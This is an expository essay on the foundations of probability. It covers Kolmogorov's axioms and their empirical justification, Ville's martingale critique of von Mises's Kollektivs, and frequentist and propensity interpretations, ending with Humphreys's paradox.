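But the zone within 30 degrees of the equator covers half the area of the globe. (The share of the area within φ degrees of the equator is sin φ, and sin 30° = 1/2.) Suppose we cut the globe into equal wedges from pole to pole, like the segments of an orange. By symmetry, half the surface of each wedge is in the zone. So if we learn which wedge the point is on, the probability that it is in the zone is 1/2, however thin the wedges are. A meridian is the limit of these wedges as they get thinner. Positions along a meridian are not equally likely because the wedges are widest at the equator.

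The figure of 1/3 is correct for the same circle and the same random point under a different partition. A meridian and its continuation on the far side of the globe form a full circle. We can cut the globe into parallel slices instead of wedges, with this circle in the middle slice. A thin middle slice has the same width all the way round, so positions along the circle are equally likely and the probability is 1/3.

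Kolmogorov concluded that we cannot speak of a conditional probability given an isolated hypothesis of probability 0. The latitude of a point on a great circle has a probability distribution only if we treat the circle as one member of a partition, such as the family of all great circles through the two poles. The partition into meridians gives 1/2.

Borel had already explained in 1909 why Bertrand's second answer was wrong, and his requirement was stricter. He asked how someone would measure which meridian the point is on. If we find the longitude from the stars, we measure an angle with some small error, and the same error covers a wider strip of ground at the equator than near the poles. We therefore learn only that the point is on a thin wedge, which has positive probability. In Borel's view, an event of probability 0 makes sense as a condition only if it approximates a real observation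 of this kind.

Paul Lévy gave an example in 1959 in which Kolmogorov's requirement is too weak. We choose a number between 0 and 1 at random, and put two numbers in the same cell if their difference is a ratio of whole numbers. Kolmogorov's definition applies because the cells form a partition, but it allows the chosen number to have the same distribution after we learn its cell as before. The cell has probability 0 under that distribution, so we would give probability 0 to the number being in a cell we know it is in. No measurement could have such a cell as its result, even approximately, so Borel's requirement excludes the question. Kolmogorov and Boris Gnedenko in 1949, and David Blackwell in 1956, proposed extra conditions on probability spaces that rule out such cases.

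### Two principles about experience

Between the first five axioms and the sixth there are two pages on how the theory relates to the world of experience. Kolmogorov wrote in a footnote that he had largely followed von Mises there. He began with a set of conditions that we can repeat as often as we like, such as two tosses of a coin. Ω contains every result that we regard as possible beforehand, here the four combinations of heads and tails. Under further conditions, which Kolmogorov did not discuss, each event has a probability with two properties:

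- **Principle A.** If we repeat the conditions a large number of times, n, and the event happens m times, we can be practically certain that m/n will differ only slightly from the probability.
- **Principle B.** If the probability is very small, we can be practically certain that the event will not happen when we realise the conditions just once.

Principle A is a finite version of von Mises's idea that a probability is the limit of a frequency. Principle B is Cournot's principle in its strong form. Shafer and Vovk observe that Kolmogorov thus combined a German tradition with a French one.

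Kolmogorov then used frequencies to justify his axioms. A frequency m/n is never negative, which supports Axiom III. The full set of outcomes happens every time, so its frequency is 1, as in Axiom IV. For Axiom V, suppose that 600 throws of a die give 98 ones and 105 twos. "One or two" has then happened 203 times, and

203/600 = 98/600 + 105/600

Frequencies of incompatible events always add up in this way. By Principle A, probabilities are close to frequencies in a long series, so it seems appropriate to make probabilities add up too. This is not a strict proof, because the probabilities only approximate the frequencies. If all three probabilities are within 0.001 of the frequencies, the addition rule could still be wrong by up to 0.003. But the possible error shrinks as the series gets longer, and an exact rule is the simplest one that fits. No similar argument supports Axiom VI, since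 a series of throws gives us only finitely many frequencies to compare.

Kolmogorov did not think that every uncertain event has a probability. In a 1951 encyclopedia article, which Shafer and Vovk quote, he called the existence of a definite probability a hypothesis that we must verify or justify in each case. If probability is instead a degree of belief, this restriction does not apply, because a person can be more or less confident of anything.

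He also warned that when many statements are each practically certain, it may not be practically certain that all of them are true. Suppose that in each of 1,000 independent series of throws, the frequency has a 99.9% chance of being close to the probability. We can be practically certain about any one series, but the chance that the frequency is close in all 1,000 is only about 37%.

### Why there are two principles

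Principle A looks unnecessary, because it seems to follow from Principle B. The book contains a version of the law of large numbers, the modern name for Bernoulli's theorem and its extensions. Let p be the probability of an event in each of n independent trials. The probability that its frequency differs from p by more than ε is then at most

p(1 − p) / (nε²)

This is never more than 1/(4nε²). For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and ε = 0.03, the upper bound is 1/36. The true probability is far smaller, but even this rough bound approaches 0 as n grows. For large n, Principle B then rules out a large gap between frequency and probability, as Borel and Lévy often argued.

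The argument has some hidden assumptions. Principle B is about a single realisation of the conditions, so n realisations must count as one large experiment for the principle to apply to them. The trials must also be independent. Kolmogorov defined two events as independent if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities, and he thought this concept distinguished probability theory from the rest of measure theory. But the definition does not help us decide whether two real events are independent. Kolmogorov called that problem one of the most important in the philosophy of the natural sciences, along with the nature of probability itself, and left it outside his book. Shafer and Vovk add that a model accurate enough for one trial may be less accurate for a long series, making its predictions of near-certainty unreliable.

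In the working paper *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (August 2026), Vovk considers four explanations for the second principle. The first is that Kolmogorov did not allow several trials to count as one experiment, but Vovk objects that this would severely limit the use of the theory. Another is that Kolmogorov allowed combined experiments but did not want to assume that the trials are independent. A third is that a probability of 0 is only approximate and becomes less accurate over many trials, but Vovk thinks this does not fit what we know of Kolmogorov's rigour.

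He is most convinced by the explanation that Principle A serves a different purpose. It gives us a way to measure probabilities, at least in principle, and the reason for adopting the axioms. Kolmogorov's original title for the two pages, which means "empirical justification of the axioms", supports this explanation. The order of the argument also supports it, because we prove the law of large numbers from the axioms. Deriving Principle A from that law and then using the principle to justify the axioms would be circular.

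### Events of probability zero

Kolmogorov ended the two pages by pointing out that although an impossible event has probability 0, an event with probability 0 need not be impossible. By Principle B, such an event is practically certain not to happen on a single trial, but he wrote that this does not rule it out in a sufficiently long series of trials. Principle A implies only that its frequency will then be very small, for example 1/n if it happens once in n trials.

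This is hard to reconcile with the axioms. Suppose an event has probability 0 on each of a million trials. By Axiom V, whether or not the trials are independent, the probability that it happens at least once is at most the sum of the million probabilities, which is 0. If Principle B applies to the whole series, we can be practically certain that the event will not happen at all. With countable additivity, the same is true of an infinite series.

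Vovk shows that the remark is nevertheless consistent with Axioms I to V, as long as nobody fixes the number of trials in advance. His proof uses a probability function for endless series of trials that is finitely but not countably additive. Suppose, for example, that the event happens exactly once, on a trial chosen by a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. The probability that it happens on any given trial is 0, and so is the probability that it happens in the first million trials, but the probability that it happens at some point is 1. If we stop as soon as it happens, on trial n, its frequency is 1/n, as in Kolmogorov's example.

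For any fixed number of trials, this model makes the same predictions as one in which the event never happens, and the trials are independent in both. Axiom VI rules the model out, because it rules out the lottery. The remark is therefore inconsistent with the full set of axioms if an endless series counts as one experiment. Kolmogorov introduced Axiom VI only in the next chapter.

Kolmogorov probably did not have such a model in mind. No one can construct it explicitly, since the proof that it exists depends on the axiom of choice or something similar. "A sufficiently long series" most naturally means a finite series of some fixed length, and on that reading the remark conflicts with Axiom V as well. The second Russian edition, published in 1974, softens the remark and omits the example of 1/n. Still, Vovk's result gives a precise sense in which Axiom VI goes beyond the empirical justification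 Kolmogorov offered for the other five.

### The letter to Fréchet

Kolmogorov returned to the connection between the axioms and experience in a letter to Fréchet of 3 August 1939, which Shafer and Vovk translate. He agreed with Fréchet that a formal system of axioms should come with an analysis of its real meaning, and said that the analysis in his book was perhaps too brief.

In the letter he compared three possible theories. The first uses Kollektivs that are finite but very large, with approximately stable frequencies. Kolmogorov thought that only this theory reflects experience truthfully, but it cannot be purely mathematical, because terms such as "very large" have no exact definition. The second uses infinite Kollektivs and limits of frequencies, as von Mises did in his mathematics. The mathematician Abraham Wald had recently shown that such a theory can be free of contradiction. But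 real Kollektivs are finite, so Kolmogorov considered it an idealisation, connected to experience in the same way as any other axiomatic theory. The third is a system of axioms like his own. We can see its practical value directly from the approximate theory of finite Kollektivs, without infinite ones, and this seemed to him the simplest procedure.

The book of 1933 therefore contained a frequentist interpretation of probability as well as a calculus. Kolmogorov knew that areas and volumes could also satisfy his axioms, but according to Shafer and Vovk, he did not regard them as probabilities in the concrete sense, which for him was about frequencies. But the calculus did not depend on this view. In a footnote to the two pages on experience, he told readers interested only in the mathematics that they could skip those pages, because nothing later in the book relies on them.

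## How the axioms became standard, 1934 to 1955

Shafer and Vovk conclude that mathematicians absorbed Kolmogorov's axioms slowly, and that the axioms came to dominate research and advanced teaching only after the Second World War. Mathematicians who had been active in the 1930s sometimes remembered the effect of his book as more sudden. Shafer and Vovk quote Mark Kac, a Polish-American probabilist, who wrote in 1985 that the book had made probability a respectable branch of pure mathematics. But in 1982 Kac had written that it was "little noticed in Lwów", where he was a student, and that its abstractness had frightened him away. They also quote Lévy, who recalled in 1970 that when the book reached him he realised what a chance he had lost. Yet he seems to have noticed one of its theorems only in 1936, and he never used the axioms in his own research.

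The warmest early review came from William Feller, a young mathematician in Kiel, who wrote in 1934 that the axiom system was "certainly the simplest imaginable". In the same year Henry Rietz of Iowa more cautiously called the book an important contribution to a more logical development of the subject. Two other German reviewers were neutral. They compared Kolmogorov's system with that of Erhard Tornier, which stayed closer to frequencies and did not rely on countable additivity. A few people put the axioms to work at once. The American mathematician Joseph Doob used them in 1934 to try to make the method of maximum likelihood rigorous. (This method estimates an unknown quantity by the value that would make the observed data most probable.)

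In Italy, Francesco Cantelli had his own abstract theory, and he debated it with von Mises throughout the 1930s without citing Kolmogorov. The first French acknowledgement of Kolmogorov's book may have been a talk Fréchet gave in Oslo in 1936, in which he said that the foundations of probability had changed little. Fréchet had already proposed axioms based on additive set functions in his lectures of 1929–1930, according to a zbMATH Open review (2026) of a study by the historian Matthias Cléry.

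### The Geneva colloquium

In October 1937 most of the world's leading probabilists met in Geneva. They disagreed over whether probability theory should begin with Kollektivs, which von Mises had defined as infinite sequences whose frequencies converge to the same limits in every admissible subsequence. Von Mises had criticised Kolmogorov in 1936 for avoiding them. Neither man could attend, but both sent written contributions.

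An old doubt about Kollektivs was whether they exist. A selection rule decides whether to include the next toss by looking at the tosses so far. If every function of the earlier tosses counts as a rule, then for any sequence with infinitely many heads some rule happens to select exactly the heads, so no sequence passes every test. Abraham Wald, a mathematician from Vienna, proved that Kollektivs do exist if the rules are countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This restriction is mild, because a logical system has only countably many formulas in which to state a rule.

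Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, explain Wald's method for a finite list. Take a list of two rules, "select every toss" and "select each toss that follows a head". Tosses that follow a head form one group, because both rules select them, and the remaining tosses form another. Within each group, Wald's method alternates heads and tails, starting with heads. Toss 1 follows nothing and is the first in its group, so it is heads. Toss 2 follows a head and is the first in its group, so it is heads too. Toss 3 also follows a head, so it is tails, and toss 4 is tails because it is the second in the other group. The result is

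HHTTHHTTHHTT…

Half of all the tosses are heads, and so are half of those that follow a head. The pattern is plainly not random, and the rule "select each toss that follows two heads" would show this. But if that rule is on the list, the method produces a different, less regular sequence that also passes that test.

The colloquium accepted Wald's proof, which settled the question of consistency. Cramér, de Finetti, Feller, Fréchet and Lévy still spoke against Kollektivs as a foundation. Fréchet included an objection by his student Jean Ville, who announced it without proof in 1936 and published the full argument in his 1939 thesis.

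### Ville's objection

In Wald's construction, each group of tosses starts with heads and then alternates between tails and heads. Heads therefore never fall behind tails, either within a group or in the whole sequence. Their lead never exceeds the number of groups, so the frequency of heads converges to 1/2, but only from above. The same is true of any infinite subsequence that a rule on the list selects, because it consists of complete groups.

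If the list of rules is countably infinite, a rule might select each of its tosses in a new combination with other rules. The method makes the first toss in every combination heads, so that rule would select only heads. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein (2006), in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, avoid this by ignoring rules further down the list until the earlier ones have appeared often enough without them. (They swap heads and tails, so heads never lead.) For any countable list of rules, some sequence therefore passes all the tests even though its frequency of heads approaches 1/2 from one side.

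A fair coin almost never behaves like this. The probability that heads never fall behind tails is about 8% for the first 100 tosses and 0.8% for the first 10,000, and it approaches 0 as the series gets longer. In an endless series, tails therefore take the lead at some point with probability 1. A theorem known as the law of the iterated logarithm is more precise. It implies that, with probability 1, the number of heads in n tosses will exceed n/2 infinitely often by nearly

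√(n ln ln n / 2)

and will also fall short of n/2 infinitely often by nearly as much. For a million tosses this margin is about 1,150. Ville's sequence never falls short of n/2 at all.

Von Mises's second condition excludes a gambler who can choose only when to bet. Ville also let the gambler vary his stakes, as long as he never bets more than he has. Suppose a gambler with €3 thinks that heads will not fall behind tails at any point in the first three tosses. He bets all €3 on heads at even odds, and has €6 if he wins. He then bets €2 on heads, and has either €8 or €4. With €8 he can stop, since heads lead by two and cannot fall behind on the third toss. With €4 the score is level, so he bets everything on heads. Heads never fall behind in three of the eight possible sequences. He turns his €3 into €8 in those three and loses everything in the other five.

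The same method works for any event that depends on a fixed number of tosses. If the event has probability ε, a suitable strategy multiplies the gambler's money by 1/ε whenever the event happens. For the event that heads do not fall behind in 10,000 tosses, this factor is about 125. The gambler can also divide one euro among infinitely many strategies, putting 50 cents on one that multiplies its stake by at least 4, 25 cents on one that multiplies it by at least 16, 12.5 cents on one that multiplies it by at least 64, and so on. If heads never fall behind, these strategies bring in at least €2, €4, €8 and so on, so his wealth grows without limit while he risks only the original euro.

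Ville used the word "martingale" for the gambler's capital as a function of the tosses so far. If x is a series of tosses, and xH and xT are the same series with one more head or tail, the capital m satisfies

m(x) = (m(xH) + m(xT)) / 2

because the bets are at even odds. In the example, the €6 after one head is the average of €8 and €4. Ville proved that for every event of probability 0 there is a martingale that never becomes negative and grows without limit if the event happens. A single betting strategy can therefore expose any violation of a law that holds with probability 1, which no countable list of selection rules can do.

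This damaged Kollektivs as a foundation in two ways. They did not exclude every gambling system, although excluding such systems had been the main argument for von Mises's second condition. They also left out part of the existing theory, the law of the iterated logarithm. Borel's followers in France, who relied on Cournot's principle, considered this law as much a prediction as the convergence of frequencies, since both have probability 1. In their view, a definition of randomness should not guarantee one without the other.

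Wald replied that critics who had complained that Kollektivs excluded some sequences now complained that they excluded too few. He doubted that every such law was as important as the convergence of frequencies. He also proposed a stronger definition that excluded Ville's examples, but Fréchet objected that it lost the simplicity that had made von Mises's idea attractive. Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no reason to change his theory. This was defensible for someone who regarded probability as an applied science, since nobody will ever observe an endless series. Lieb and colleagues mention that the logician Michiel van Lambalgen has questioned whether Ville's objection is as devastating as most people believe.

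Few people at the time understood Ville's alternative. Von Mises admitted that he did not, and Lévy wrote in 1964 that he had never quite understood the definition of a martingale. Ville's result therefore probably did not decide the matter for most mathematicians. Bienvenu and colleagues give the more practical reason that starting with a probability function was simpler than deriving it from an underlying Kollektiv. By the 1950s nearly all mathematical work on probability and statistics used Kolmogorov's framework.

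### Textbooks and continuous time

Mathematicians who rejected Kollektivs did not necessarily use Kolmogorov's system yet. At Geneva the statistician Jerzy Neyman explained the foundations of probability without mentioning Kolmogorov, and he had his own way of conditioning on events of probability 0. Even Feller, who called Kolmogorov's axioms the starting point of most modern theoretical research, did not mention the new treatment of conditional probability. The American mathematician Paul Halmos later recalled finding that treatment puzzling and unconvincing.

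The Swedish statistician Harald Cramér was the first textbook author to adopt the axioms, in *Random Variables and Probability Distributions* (1937). He used them again in *Mathematical Methods of Statistics* (1946). Shafer and Vovk point out that Cramér did not need the new ideas in Kolmogorov's book for either one. He did not need to consider infinitely many variables at once, and he did not mention conditional probability in the 1937 book.

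Ville started a seminar in Paris in 1937, and its younger members, including Michel Loève, argued for the axioms against the resistance of Borel and Lévy. The war and persecution interrupted work across Europe. Loève was interned at Drancy until the liberation of Paris, and Wald, who had fled to the United States in 1938, lost most of his family in the Holocaust. In 1950 Kolmogorov's book appeared in English, and his student Boris Gnedenko published a Russian textbook that followed it more closely than Cramér had. After Loève's *Probability Theory* (1955) and a translation of Gnedenko's book in 1962, the axioms were used throughout advanced teaching in English.

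By then Doob had removed the framework's most serious limitation, its poor fit with continuous time. Kolmogorov's construction starts from the probabilities of a process's values at every finite group of moments, but these do not determine what the process's paths look like. Suppose one process is 0 throughout an hour, and another is 0 except at a single randomly chosen instant, when it is 1. Any moment fixed in advance has probability 0 of being the chosen instant, so the two processes have the same probabilities for every finite group of moments, even though only the second has a jump in its path.

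In *Stochastic Processes* (1953), Doob showed how to construct probability spaces in which such questions have answers. He worked with versions of a process whose values at countably many times determine their behaviour at all other times, so that an event about the whole path reduces to one about countably many variables. He also added a growing family of collections of events, now called a filtration, to represent what an observer knows at each time. This allowed him to extend Ville's martingales beyond coin tosses to random quantities in general, which he defined as martingales if their expected future value, given everything known so far, is their present value.

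Kolmogorov's definition of conditional probability also needed repair. He defined it separately for each event, and in 1948 Jean Dieudonné gave an example in which the resulting numbers cannot be combined into a single probability function. Doob gave conditions under which they can. Lévy conceded in 1954 that Doob's approach was effective.

Dieudonné belonged to Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who were rewriting mathematics from abstract structures under a shared pseudonym. The group remained unconvinced, because it considered a set with a collection of events neither algebraic enough nor topological enough to be a proper structure. (Topology studies properties, such as continuity, that depend on which points are near each other.) Its members preferred to define measures on spaces that already have a topology. They had a point, since Kolmogorov's construction for infinitely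 many variables can fail in spaces without a suitable topology, and continuous paths are a topological idea. But the historian Bernard Bru thinks their disdain harmed French probability theory in the 1950s and 1960s.

### The philosophy left behind

In his 1946 book, Cramér repeated both of Kolmogorov's principles for relating probability to experience, but he mistakenly treated the one about single trials as a special case of the one about frequencies. Shafer and Vovk know of no other textbook that adopted the principles, and Gnedenko left them out. Philosophers did not make up for this omission. In 1939 Ernest Nagel listed Kolmogorov among several people who had proposed abstract axioms, but he did not mention Kolmogorov's frequentism, and he offered nine possible interpretations of the calculus. Kolmogorov himself wrote little about how to interpret probability, and writing more would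 have been dangerous in Stalin's Soviet Union.

In September 1940 von Mises and Doob debated the foundations of probability at a meeting of statisticians in New Hampshire, and their papers appeared the following year. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises wrote that probability theory describes mass phenomena and repeated events, and cannot be used to judge how probable it is that Napoleon existed. He could accept all of Kolmogorov's axioms as part of his own theory, but "in no way as a substitute" for defining probability by frequencies.

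Von Mises supported this with an example. A player wins each game with probability 0.6, and whoever wins most of three games wins the set. If the players always play all three, she wins a set with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.648. In practice they stop once somebody has won two games, and the next game begins a new set, so the games are grouped into sets differently. Everyone still expects her to win the same share of sets. He claimed that only a theory with randomness built into it could explain why.

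This claim was too strong. If the games are independent, she wins in two games with probability 0.36 and in three with probability 0.288, for the same total of 0.648. Doob had also proved in 1936 that applying a selection rule to independent trials leaves their probabilities unchanged. Von Mises's assumption about Kollektivs is therefore a theorem about independent trials in Kolmogorov's framework, where it holds with probability 1.

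Doob rejected all philosophical explanation of probability and offered no rival definition. He said the meaning of a probability statement should be left to the people who use probability in the real world. He had already taken a similar line in his review of von Mises's book. Doob (1937) wanted a mathematical theory that runs parallel to the physical facts but "has its own independent justification". His work on processes also fitted badly with Kolmogorov's account of experience, which begins with conditions we can repeat as often as we like. When a single outcome is the entire path of a process over many years, we may never be able to repeat it.

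By 1963 Kolmogorov was complaining that the mathematical success of his axioms had led many mathematicians to lose interest in how probability theory applies to the world. Shafer and Vovk think this is still true.

### Why these axioms

One explanation for the axioms' success is their generality. At Geneva, Feller responded to the complaint that the axioms covered too much. He asked whether anyone could find a relation between probabilities that they left out. But hardly anyone was using this generality in 1937, and Cramér's textbooks did without it, so generality explains the axioms' later success better than their early support.

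New theorems cannot explain the early support either, because the book was mainly an exposition and readers ignored its most original chapter. Kolmogorov's earlier theorems probably did more to win support. Shafer and Vovk argue that those theorems gave him the authority to say that the classical rules and countable additivity were enough. The gaps in the book may also have helped, because they gave younger mathematicians problems to work on.

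Largely because of Hilbert, axioms were in fashion, so probability was likely to be axiomatized in some form. This does not explain why Kolmogorov's axioms became the standard, because von Mises and Cantelli also had axioms, and Bourbaki, a group as devoted to axioms as anyone, rejected Kolmogorov's framework.

Neutrality between interpretations made the axioms easy to adopt. Cramér could use them as a frequentist, Doob could use them without any interpretation, and von Mises could accept them as consequences of his own definition. The neutrality was incomplete, since de Finetti rejected countable additivity on philosophical grounds. Neutrality alone was also not enough, since Slutsky's calculus of 1922 was just as neutral and did not become standard. No one had shown that it could handle the problems probabilists wanted to work on, as Doob did for Kolmogorov's axioms.

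## Probability in the world: frequencies, propensities and best systems

By the 1950s mathematicians could work with Kolmogorov's axioms without deciding what a probability is. But physicists give a radium atom a chance of decaying that does not seem to depend on what anyone believes. If this chance is part of the physical world, it must measure something in that world.

### Counting actual cases

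The simplest candidate is a frequency. After discussing the proportion of boys and girls among births, the English logician John Venn concluded in 1876 that "probability is nothing but that proportion". This view, called finite frequentism, defines the probability of an attribute in a finite class as the share of members that have it. We can find such probabilities by counting, and they obey all of Kolmogorov's axioms. They obey countable additivity because only finitely many incompatible events can have a frequency above 0.

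Finite frequentism has odd consequences for coins. If nobody ever tosses a coin, it has no probability of heads, although a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. A coin tossed once has a probability of heads of 0 or 1, and a coin tossed an odd number of times cannot be fair. A fair coin has only about a 0.08% chance of landing heads exactly 500,000 times in a million tosses, so nearly every coin tossed a million times would count as biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares frequencies with thermometer readings, which are evidence of the temperature but can mislead. But finite frequentism equates probability with frequency, so a series of tosses could never mislead. Hájek (1996), in *“Mises redux” — Redux*, collected fifteen arguments against the view.

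A defender can fairly answer that in large classes the difference between 0.5 and 0.5003 hardly matters, but we still have to choose the class. This is the reference-class problem. Anna is 60, smokes, and swims every day, and she wants to know the probability that she will live to 80. Suppose that of the 1,000 women in her town who are 60 this year, 700 will reach 80. Of the 200 who smoke, 100 will. Of the 100 who swim every day, 85 will, and of the four who do both, three will. Her probability is then 0.7, 0.5, 0.85 or 0.75, depending on the class. All four figures are correct as frequencies, but Anna needs one number to decide whether to buy a pension that pays until she dies.

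The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But this makes Anna's probability depend on which records people happen to keep, which is strange for a physical fact. If we ignore the records and keep adding details about her, we end up with a class that contains only Anna, and the frequency in it is 0 or 1. Von Mises responded to this single-case problem by accepting that single cases have no probabilities. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". This answer is adequate for an insurer, which sells thousands of policies, but not for Anna, who will buy only one.

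### Limits of endless series

Von Mises avoided the problem of the odd number of tosses by defining probabilities in infinite sequences. Since no real coin lasts forever, his followers must say what the frequency of heads would approach if the tosses never ended. This version of the view is called hypothetical frequentism.

There may be no fact about what would happen. A coin that someone tosses once and then melts down would have to survive infinitely many tosses, which might require different laws of nature. Even if it did, a fair coin could land heads every time, although the probability of this is 0. The limit also depends on the order of the results. If the tosses alternate, HTHTHT…, the frequency of heads approaches 1/2, but if we reorder the same tosses as HHTHHT…, it approaches 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tosses on a train that moves back and forth, where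 ordering the results from west to east would be as natural as ordering them in time and could give a different limit.

Limiting frequencies also violate countable additivity, as the densities in Kolmogorov's 1929 paper did. If a machine prints an endless series of tickets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each number has a limiting frequency of 0. These frequencies add up to 0, but every ticket has a number, so they should add up to 1.

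Axiom I requires the events to form a field, but the events with limiting frequencies do not form one. Suppose lamp A flashes at every odd second. Lamp B flashes at odd seconds up to second 10, at even seconds up to second 100, at odd seconds up to second 1,000, and so on. Each lamp flashes half the time in the long run, so "A flashes" and "B flashes" both have limiting frequencies. But "A and B both flash" has none, because the share of seconds in which both flash is 5% after 100 seconds, 45.5% after 1,000 and 4.55% after 10,000, and it never converges. Von Mises could exclude the lamps, because his first condition requires the frequency of every combination to converge. To exclude every failure of countable additivity, he would have had to add countable additivity as a further condition.

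Steeger (2024), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, defends a more modest use of the limits. He distinguishes an idealisation, a separate model that resembles its target, from an approximation, an inexact description of the target itself. He thinks Hájek's arguments are good reasons against treating hypothetical frequencies as idealisations, but not against treating them as approximations. The endless series then need not exist even in imagination, as long as its limit roughly describes the target. But an approximate description does not tell us exactly what a probability is, and Steeger reports a rough consensus among philosophers of probability that frequentism fails as an analysis of the concept.

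Kolmogorov had told Fréchet in 1939 that real Kollektivs are finite, and in the 1960s he returned to finite series. He first defined a finite sequence as random if a limited number of simple selection rules all gave nearly the same frequencies. In 1965 he proposed measuring a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A sequence is random if no program much shorter than it can print it. This explains why random sequences of heads and tails have roughly equal numbers of each. Sequences of 10,000 tosses with exactly 6,000 heads are few enough to number using about 9,700 binary digits each, so a program can print any of them from a number almost 300 digits shorter than the sequence. The definition depends slightly on the programming language. It applies to a sequence as a whole, so it does not give Anna a probability.

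### Popper's propensities

The philosopher Karl Popper was a frequentist in the 1930s, but he later thought he had mishandled the probabilities of single events. The problem was urgent because physicists used quantum mechanics to calculate probabilities for individual particles. In 1957 he proposed that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of an experimental arrangement to produce an outcome. He developed the idea in a 1959 paper, which was reprinted in an anthology as *A propensity interpretation of probability* (2010).

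One of Popper's arguments concerns a die loaded so that it lands on six a quarter of the time. Suppose an endless series of throws of this die includes two or three throws of a fair die. These are too few to change the limiting frequency of sixes, which is 1/4. If probability is the frequency in the series, the probability of a six on the fair throws is also 1/4, but surely it is 1/6. A frequentist can object that the fair throws belong in a series of their own. Popper answered that only the conditions that produce a throw determine which series it belongs in, so we should ascribe the probability to those conditions.

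Popper thought the two-slit experiment supported this. When physicists send electrons one at a time through a screen with two slits, electrons reach some places behind the screen if either slit is open alone, but almost never if both are open. An electron's probability of arriving at such a place therefore depends on the whole arrangement, including the slit that, on an ordinary picture, it did not go through. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had proposed something similar in 1910, when he wrote that a die has a "would-be" comparable to a man's habit. Popper differed from Peirce in attributing the propensity to the die together with the way somebody throws it, rather than to the die alone.

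Popper's early papers leave open what a propensity is a tendency to do. On a long-run theory, such as that of the British philosopher Donald Gillies, repeatable conditions have a propensity to produce certain frequencies. A fair die has a very strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws. On a single-case theory, such as that of the American philosopher Ronald Giere, the die has a weak tendency to land on three on the next throw, and 1/6 measures its strength. The long-run theory is easier to test, but only the single-case theory directly gives the next throw a probability. *Single-case probabilities* (1991), by Popper's student David Miller, argues that no other objective account makes proper sense of such probabilities. But a single-case theory must explain why propensities are connected to frequencies. The law of large numbers helps only if propensities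 obey the axioms and the throws are independent.

*Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability* develops the objection that both theories have to use probability to explain what a propensity is. In a long series of throws, a fair die will very probably, but not certainly, land on three about a sixth of the time. On a single throw, its weak tendency to land on three produces a three only with probability 1/6. Giere answered by treating propensity as a basic physical quantity, like electric charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Christopher Hitchcock's doubts about this comparison. Physicists discovered by experiment that like charges repel, but it is hard to imagine an experiment that would show whether propensities add up to 1.

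### Humphreys's paradox

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that propensities do not in fact obey the axioms. His example is a photon that may reach a half-silvered mirror and, if it does, may pass through. Let I be the event that it reaches the mirror, and T the event that the mirror transmits it. The photon has a propensity of 0.5 to reach the mirror. If it gets there, it has a propensity of 0.5 to pass through, and if it does not, it cannot pass through. Its total probability of transmission is

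P(T) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.25

Bayes's theorem, which follows from the multiplication rule, reverses a conditional probability:

P(I | T) = P(T | I) × P(I) / P(T) = 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1

But T happens after I. If later events cannot alter earlier propensities, the photon's propensity to reach the mirror is the same whether or not it later passes through, so P(I | T) = P(I) = 0.5. The multiplication rule then also fails, because it gives two different probabilities that the photon both reaches the mirror and passes through. P(I) × P(T | I) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but P(T) × P(I | T) is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

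The answer of 1 is right for frequencies and degrees of belief. Of 1,000 photons, we expect about 500 to reach the mirror and 250 to pass through, and all of those 250 reached it. Anyone who detects a photon behind the mirror can therefore be sure that it reached the mirror. The paradox arises only for propensities, because a propensity is supposed to be a tendency to bring something about, and passing through a mirror does not bring about arriving at it.

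Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, considers two alternatives to 0.5 as the value of a backward propensity. First, if a conditional propensity measures causal influence, P(I | T) should be 0, because later events do not influence earlier ones. This also conflicts with Bayes's theorem. Second, the value might have to be 0 or 1, because by the time of T the photon has either reached the mirror or not. This agrees with Bayes's theorem for a transmitted photon, but not in a slightly different case. Suppose a detector behind the mirror clicks for every transmitted photon and also for a tenth of those that miss the mirror. Given a click, Bayes's theorem puts the probability that the photon reached the mirror at 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, rather than 0 or 1.

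Humphreys concludes that propensities are not probabilities, and that the usual theory of probability is therefore not a universal theory of chance. James Fetzer and Donald Nute went further and constructed a different calculus for causal tendencies. Mauricio Suárez gives a less drastic reply in *Propensities and pragmatism*, where he returns to Peirce. He keeps the ordinary calculus for chances but does not identify chances with propensities. A propensity shows itself in chances, and *The Chances of Propensities* represents these with a separate probability function for each set of conditions, rather than with conditional probabilities. In the photon's case, the function for arrival at the mirror would give transmission a probability of 0.5, and no function would be needed for photons that have already passed through.

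One can also keep conditional propensities but allow them in only one direction. In the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi's axioms, conditional probability is basic and P(T | I) can exist without P(I | T), which blocks the derivation. However, the philosopher Aidan Lyon has pointed out that Rényi's axioms, like Kolmogorov's, sometimes require conditional probabilities between events that have no propensity relation.

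Miller and Christopher McCurdy instead interpret P(I | T) as the propensity of the initial set-up to develop so that the photon reaches the mirror, given that it develops so that the photon passes through. The value is 1, but this involves no backward influence because both events lie in the future of the set-up. Schwarz likewise attaches probabilities to set-ups and defines conditional probabilities as ratios. The propensity of a die throw to give a two, conditional on an even number, is then 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

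Humphreys gives two answers. First, he describes a radioactive source inside an imperfect detector, and argues that nothing in the source before an emission makes a later detection relevant to whether the emission will happen. This seems to assume that the conditional propensity must reflect a cause, which Miller and McCurdy deny. His second, stronger answer is that if a conditional propensity is only a ratio of two unconditional ones, it is no longer a tendency that connects the two events, and this connection was much of the appeal of propensities.

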